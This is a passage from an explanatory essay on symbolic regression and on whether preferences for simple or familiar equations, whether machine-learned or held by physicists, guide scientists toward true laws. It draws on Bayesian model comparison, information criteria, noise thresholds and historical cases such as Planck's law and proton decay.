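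In at least one case, deep nesting came from a rule people chose rather than from the search. The nested exponentials that ranked first in the inflation study were found by an exhaustive search, so the cause was the structure penalty, which rises little when a symbol is repeated. Nobody chose that penalty to get nested exponentials, so the preference is best described as a side effect of an inherited bias. PySR's nested sines for gravity are harder to classify because PySR doesn't test every formula.

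### A network that learned orbits

Neural networks can form preferences without being trained on formulas. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its outputs. The resulting formulas contained nested sines and cosines, looked nothing like Newton's law, and changed with the sample of solar systems.

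The network had therefore learned to predict orbits without acquiring a tendency to use Newton's law on a related problem. Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law from a neural network, but they had built in several physical assumptions and a small set of operators. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of what looks human in the Lemos result came from what people had supplied.

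Two replies from 2026 show how much a model's findings depend on how it is set up and trained. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues had a transformer predict orbital positions as continuous numbers rather than choose from a list of small regions, and added noise to the positions it saw during training. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces.

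The last change, limiting how much history the network receives, builds in a physical assumption. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's current position and velocity are enough to determine where it goes next, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. A network given a long history can fit an ellipse to it without computing a force. The researchers didn't give the network Newton's law, but they ruled out this easier alternative, so the network's preference for forces comes partly from them.

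*The Observer Effect in World Models* questions the method of measurement instead. Training a network further can change what it has learned, so a strange force law might come from the extra training. When the researchers left the network unchanged and applied only a linear readout to its internal values, they found a quantity that followed the inverse-square pattern. On this account, the same network can seem to have learned Newton's law or something quite different, depending on how researchers test it.

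### Tests that could separate the two

To find the source of a preference, researchers can change one possible source and keep everything else the same. The inflation study is the clearest example so far, because its exhaustive search ruled out missed formulas up to the size limit. Sousa and colleagues ranked the formulas with two operator sets, each with and without a prior learned from published potentials. The first set included squares, cubes, square roots and sines, while the second replaced these with general powers. These were the winners:

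| Operator set | Standard structure cost | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| With squares, roots and sines | exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) | θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) |
| With general powers | exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) | θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) |

Removing the prior changed the winner in both cases, so the familiar look of θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) came from published potentials. But even with the learned prior, the search with general powers chose a formula with the variable in both the base and the exponent, unlike any of the 58 potentials used to fit that prior. Martín and colleagues ran the same kind of test on dark matter haloes, and the same formula won with either prior.

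The choice of prior also affected the formulas' physical predictions. Without the learned prior, the high-ranking formulas tended to predict gravitational waves about 0.1% as strong as the early ripples in density. With it, more of them predicted about 1%. Astronomers expect the Simons Observatory to detect or rule out waves above roughly 0.3%, so an inherited preference for certain forms of equation could change whether they expect it to detect the waves.

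Changing the operator set did not change the winner under the standard cost. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the choice of operators doesn't matter, because both sets included the exponential function, and a set without it would have ruled out the winning formula. The change did affect lower-ranked formulas. The set with squares and roots produced a few that resembled published ones, such as θ₀ − e^(2φ), while nested functions completely dominated the list from the other set.

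Bartlett and colleagues applied several scoring rules to the same exhaustive list of formulas for the supernova data, and each rule ranked a different formula first. Under PySR's score, the top formula was a straight line through the origin, θ₀x. Under description length it was θ₀xˣ, and under description length with the learned prior it was a sum of powers. Under fit alone it was a formula with three constants, whose exponent was itself a constant raised to the power x. Since every rule had the same candidates, these differences come from the scoring rules and not from the search.

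**Changing the search but not the score** would measure the novel biases directly, but researchers have only partly done this. On the bell-curve benchmark, exhaustive search found a short formula that PySR and three other programs missed. This shows that a search can miss a good formula, but the programs also differed in their scores and settings. A better test would give genetic programming, exhaustive search and a neural network the same operators and score, and run each many times. If only genetic programming kept returning the same odd formula while the others found better-scoring ones, the oddity would come from its small steps.

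**Training without human formulas** is the hardest test to do properly. Constantin and colleagues propose one version, an evolution experiment that has only preliminary results so far. Vafa and colleagues' network is another version. It learned from orbits alone, but people chose its design and training data. Many symbolic regression networks learn from millions of random formulas, but Bartlett and colleagues note that people still choose the operations and the range of lengths. One could train two copies of such a network, one on random formulas and one on published equations, and have both rank the same candidates. Any consistent difference between their rankings would come from the published equations.

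For a large language model, the equivalent would be to remove physics equations from the training text and retrain the model, which would be very expensive. Rewriting known laws, as in LLM-SRBench, is cheaper but removes less of the training text's influence. Even if the training text never gave Newton's law of gravitation as a formula for the distance r, a model may still identify the variables as two masses, a distance and a force, retrieve the law in its usual form, and solve it for r.

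## When machine and human preferences differ, which is the better guide to truth?

A preference is a guide to truth only if the formulas it favours are true more often than their rivals. Knowing where the preference came from doesn't show whether this is so, because physicists' taste in equations could be little more than habit, and a program's accidental bias could happen to suit the problem. There are arguments that formal simplicity and scientists' taste are both guides to truth, but all of them depend on conditions that sometimes fail.

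### Why flexible formulas get less support

The main argument for formal simplicity comes from probability theory:

1. Nobody knows the values of a formula's constants in advance, so the probability it gives to a result is an average over all the values they might have.
2. A formula with more freedom can accommodate more results, so it gives each of them a lower probability.
3. Data support a formula in proportion to the probability it gave them.
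4. So if two formulas fit equally well, the data support the less flexible one more.

Suppose one physicist holds that gravity weakens as 1/r², and another holds only that it weakens as 1/rⁿ, with every n from 0 to 5 equally plausible. An experiment then measures n as 2.00, with a standard error of 0.01. Both formulas fit perfectly, but the result is about 200 times as probable under the fixed law, so the odds shift in its favour by that factor. If the experiment had found 2.05, the odds would have shifted by a factor of about 1,300 towards the flexible law. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo stress that this penalty for flexibility is an unavoidable consequence of probability theory, so nobody has to add it by hand.

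One reply is that the size of the penalty depends on what people assume about the constants. If the second physicist had allowed only exponents from 1.5 to 2.5, the shift at 2.00 would have been 40 to 1. The argument also applies only to adjustable constants. The four nested exponentials that came first in the inflation search have none, so they incur no penalty. A program needs a prior on structures to prefer one structure to another, and the averaging doesn't supply one.

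According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested in 1921 that simpler equations have higher prior probabilities. Jeffreys later gave each law a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the sum of the order, the degree and the sizes of the coefficients of its differential equation. Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Every line y = a + bx also belongs to the family y = a + bx + cx², with c = 0, so the family of lines can't be more probable than the larger family. Jeffreys's defenders can remove the contradiction by restricting the larger family to curves where c is not zero, but the preference for lines is still an assumption.

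A much weaker preference for shorter formulas does follow from arithmetic. The probabilities of the infinitely many possible formulas can't add up to more than one, so at most 100 formulas can have a probability of 1% or more. Beyond some length, every formula must therefore have a probability below 1%. But this doesn't determine which of two short formulas is more plausible, and a prior could even give a 50-node formula the highest probability.

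### Why more data should settle the matter

Another argument is that the choice of prior matters little, because enough data will outweigh any prior that gave the true formula some chance. For example, if each measurement favours the true formula by 0.1 nats on average, about 200 measurements will offset a prior that disfavours it by 20 nats.

Real data are finite, though, and measuring over a narrow range can be as harmful as having a small sample. In the 1890s, physicists described the light from a hot object with Wien's law, which contains the factor e⁻ˣ, where x is proportional to the light's frequency divided by the object's temperature. In 1900 Max Planck replaced this factor with 1/(eˣ − 1). Wien's value is 0.7% lower than Planck's at x = 5, but 37% lower at x = 1. A program given only measurements at high x would have chosen Wien's law, which has the same number of constants and fewer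 symbols. Many physicists preferred it too, and Planck thought he had derived it from theory. Measurements at longer wavelengths then showed that it was wrong. Desmond notes that Planck's formula came partly from fitting data and was given a theoretical basis later, by quantum mechanics.

The true law may also require an operator outside the program's set, in which case the program cannot recover it from any amount of data. Suppose the law is sin(x), for x between 0 and 1, and the program can use only arithmetic. The formula x − x³/6 is wrong by at most 0.008, and adding x⁵/120 reduces this to 0.0002. As the measurements improve, the program will return longer polynomials. So if the best formula keeps getting longer as the data improve, that is a sign that something is missing from the operator set.

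*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* reports that for many important questions about systems that change over time, no algorithm can succeed just by taking in more and more data. This is a reason not to assume that a large enough sample makes every learning problem easy, although the result isn't about recovering formulas.

The Bayesian method's guarantee of the best average performance also depends on having the right prior. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare the method to an oracle that knows everything about a biased die, so no player can predict the rolls better. Nobody has that information about the laws of nature, because we can count how often sines appear in the equations physicists have written down, but not how often they appear in undiscovered laws.

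### The noise level at which preferences take over

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) worked out how much noise makes it impossible to identify the true formula from the data. They drew two formulas from the Bayesian program's prior and generated data sets of 25 to 400 points from each, with different amounts of noise. They then checked whether any other formula scored better than the true one.

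With 100 points from the first formula, the true formula won every time at low noise. It began to lose on some data sets when the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.6, and lost on virtually all of them above 2. Above about 3, most of the formulas the program sampled were trivial or very simple, such as a constant.

The researchers also derived an approximate threshold by comparing the true formula with a constant. Their equation is equivalent to

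threshold = D / √(e^(c/N) − 1), where c = 2Δ + (k − 1) ln N.

D is the standard deviation of the true formula's values over the measured range, N is the number of measurements, and k is the number of constants in the true formula. Δ is the number of nats by which the prior favours the constant over the true formula. The table gives the threshold for a formula with D = 1 and k = 3 under two priors.

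| Measurements | Threshold if Δ = 20 | Threshold if Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 5.39 |

With 10 measurements, the more favourable prior lets the program tolerate nearly three times as much noise. With 1,000, it lets the program tolerate only about a quarter more. So the choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. The real noise threshold may be lower than these figures suggest, because as noise increases, some other formula may overtake the true one before the constant does.

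Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the threshold no method can recover the true formula from the data. A scientist could still name it correctly through outside knowledge or luck, but the choice would then come from the scientist's preference rather than the data. Their experiments used artificial data with bell-curve noise, and real errors are often messier. However, the general conclusion doesn't depend on the particular prior, because every prior ranks some other formula above the true one unless it happens to rank the true one first.

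As in the straight-line test, a wrong choice matters little when the noise is very high, if scientists only want to predict similar measurements. Predictions are worst, relative to the noise, near the threshold. A wrong choice matters much more if scientists want to know the law itself or to extrapolate, as when xˣ implied an absurd early universe.

Near the threshold, many different formulas can have similar scores. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo therefore recommend averaging over formulas when the aim is prediction. If three formulas have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% and predict 10, 12 and 20, the average prediction is 13.2, whereas the top formula alone gives 10. Averaging avoids trusting a single formula, but the weights still depend on the prior, and the average isn't a law that anyone could interpret.

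### Simple in which language?

Measuring a formula's length requires a language, and any formula can be short in some language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people first examine them before some future date and blue otherwise. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", and both fit every emerald that anyone has examined. People who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would need a longer definition for "green". Similarly, a programmer could add a single symbol for any formula, and the program would count that formula as simple.

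The usual reply comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A Lisp program can run any Python program if it includes a Python interpreter. The shortest Lisp program is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of that interpreter, and the same holds in reverse. This is the invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates with these two languages. Because the limit is fixed, the difference becomes irrelevant for long enough data.

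If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, changing the language changes the complexity of a billion-bit data set by at most 0.001%. But the structure of a short formula often takes only about 10 nats, or 14 bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the limit on this change can be arbitrarily large, so the choice of language can matter greatly for short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, because any given sequence is minimally complex on some machine. The theorem is therefore little help where programs and physicists differ, since those cases mostly involve formulas of ten nodes or fewer.

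Scoring many formulas together would reduce the problem. If the score included the length of each definition, defining the tangent in terms of sine and cosine would cancel the saving on a single formula, but would add little per formula across a hundred. An arbitrary symbol that shortened only one formula would never save as much length as its definition added.

Some researchers have hoped that Solomonoff prediction, the most general version of the argument from short programs, would give a deeper justification for preferring simplicity. This method considers every program that could have generated the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that it doesn't justify the preference, and that the supposed preference is better understood as an assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that something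 computable generates the data. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that the approach fails to meet the two computability requirements that motivate it.

### Simplicity as an aid to prediction

In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, Forster and Sober (1994) defend simplicity without assuming that the world is simple, using a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Fitting a constant to data always fits some of the noise too, so a formula does better on the data used to fit it than it will on new data. Akaike showed that this raises the formula's log-likelihood by an expected one nat or so per constant, relative to new data. A fair estimate of its accuracy on new data is therefore its log-likelihood minus its number of constants, which is the basis of the Akaike information criterion (AIC).

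The same reasoning partly supports unification. The gas law cT/V needs one fewer constant than the two separate laws it replaces, so if it fits the data equally well, it should predict slightly better.

A false formula can predict better than a true one. Suppose the true law is a line plus a slight curve, the noise has a variance of 1, and leaving out the curve adds 0.02 to the average squared error. Including the curve means estimating one more constant, which adds about 1/N to the error, where N is the number of measurements. With 20 measurements that is 0.05, so the straight line predicts better. With 100 measurements it is 0.01, so the true law predicts better.

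This helps explain why the standard criteria disagree. With 100 measurements, an extra constant has to improve the fit by 1 nat under the AIC but by 2.3 nats under the BIC, so a constant that improves it by 2 nats passes the AIC and fails the BIC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Forster and Sober see no real conflict, because the AIC may be best for predictive accuracy and the BIC for probable truth. Forster thinks scientists usually care more about predictive accuracy. That seems plausible for scientists who want a quick substitute for a slow simulation, but less so for those who want to know what drove cosmic inflation.

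Akaike's result applies only to new data from the same source as the old, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy outside the measured range. It also depends on the number of constants in an equation but not the number of nodes.

Sober argues that parsimony has no single justification and depends on background facts about each subject. If two students hand in the same 2,000-word essay, it is reasonable to assume one author, because two people would rarely write the same essay independently. If both students answer "4" to "what is 2 + 2?", assuming one source is just as economical, but there is no good reason to do so. On this view, a program's general preference for short formulas is evidence only when something about the problem makes short formulas likely.

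### Taste that follows success

Scientists' taste could provide some of that background knowledge. In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), McAllister proposed a mechanism for this that he called the aesthetic induction. Scientists gradually come to find the features of successful theories beautiful, and the more successful the theories have been, the more weight scientists give those features. If a feature does go with success in some field, scientists will come to favour it, even if nobody can explain why.

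A preference for whole numbers can help or mislead scientists. In Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, dominant traits outnumbered recessive ones by an average of 2.98 to 1, and Mendel proposed that the true ratio was 3 to 1. He was right because each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene, and three of the four equally likely combinations show the dominant trait. The same preference misled the chemist William Prout, who suggested in 1815 that all atomic weights were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, because natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with two different weights.

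McAllister's account also implies that established taste lags behind theory in a scientific revolution and can count against the better theory. Astronomers had used circles successfully for many centuries before Kepler replaced them with ellipses, and Galileo never accepted the change. McAllister treats quantum theory as a similar break, because it lacked features that physicists had learned to value, such as determinism.

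People may also come to admire a feature of a successful theory that had nothing to do with its success. Circles worked for so long partly because astronomers could combine enough of them to imitate almost any motion. People tend to like what is familiar, so they may prefer a type of equation only because it is common in textbooks.

The priors that Bartlett and colleagues learned from published equations are a mechanical version of the aesthetic induction, and they too work best when the true formula resembles past successes. One advantage of the mechanical version is that researchers can inspect its weights and test it on problems with known answers.

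### Has beauty misled physics?

The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that taste has led fundamental physics astray for decades. Where new data were scarce, theorists judged ideas by their simplicity, elegance and "naturalness", which roughly means that a theory shouldn't need delicately balanced numbers. Many expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones. By the time the book appeared, the experiments had found the Higgs boson but none of these partners.

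Unification has disappointed physicists too. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory in which three of the fundamental forces are aspects of one. It implied that protons decay after roughly 10³⁰ years on average. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so nearly one should decay every day. In the 1980s physicists monitored even larger tanks, saw no decays, and ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

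Defenders of beauty as a guide to truth point to Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron, which led to the prediction of antimatter before anyone had observed it. Hossenfelder replies that successes like this came from resolving a real contradiction, in this case between quantum mechanics and special relativity. On that reading, physicists often credit beauty for successes that came from making theories consistent.

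Naturalness also has a quantitative basis. If unknown particles exist at energies around 10¹⁶ GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), their effects on the square of the Higgs boson's mass should be around 10³² GeV². The observed value is 125², or about 15,600 GeV², so separate contributions would have to cancel to about 28 digits. Many physicists find such a coincidence hard to believe. Hossenfelder replies that nobody can call it improbable without a probability distribution for the constants of nature, and there is only one universe from which to learn that distribution. Bayesian symbolic regression has the same difficulty with its prior.

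I think the best reply to Hossenfelder is that a list of beautiful failures can't show that beauty is useless unless someone also counts the ugly ones. Most proposals in fundamental physics fail, whether or not they are beautiful. Suppose that 2% of elegant proposals and 1% of inelegant ones turn out to be true. An elegant proposal is then twice as likely to be true, even though 98% of elegant proposals fail. But this reply supports only a mild preference for elegance, not the confidence with which many physicists expected supersymmetric particles at the collider.

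### When a preference should count as evidence

A program's ranking of formulas is evidence about the true law if the program could have ranked that law first. Researchers can check this by generating artificial data from a formula that ranked lower, with the same number of measurements and the same noise as the real data. If the program usually ranks another formula above it even on this artificial data, its low rank on the real data is only weak evidence against it. Bartlett and colleagues' tests with the Friedmann equation are a good example to follow.

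The lead should also be larger than the changes from arbitrary choices. If swapping one reasonable operator set for another shifts formulas' scores by 5 nats, a lead of 3 nats means little. Even large leads depend on the assumed noise. When researchers treat the size of the errors as known, a 40-nat advantage in fit shrinks to 10 if the real errors are twice the assumed size. Success on new measurements, especially outside the original range, is better evidence than any of these scores.

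A scientist's preference deserves most weight when it rests on evidence that the program didn't have, such as an established theory or an independent measurement of a constant. Scientists can compare such evidence directly with the program's score. Someone who rejects a formula with a 7-nat lead needs outside evidence that favours its rival by at least 1,100 to 1. The evidence for general relativity could plausibly give the Friedmann equation that much support, but a dislike of nested exponentials probably couldn't justify rejecting such a formula.

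Taste without such evidence deserves some weight if it developed through work on many similar problems whose answers later became known. It deserves less at the edge of a field, where new laws may not resemble old ones. A physicist's agreement with a program's choice also adds little evidence if the program's prior came from published equations, because the same successful equations shaped both judgements.
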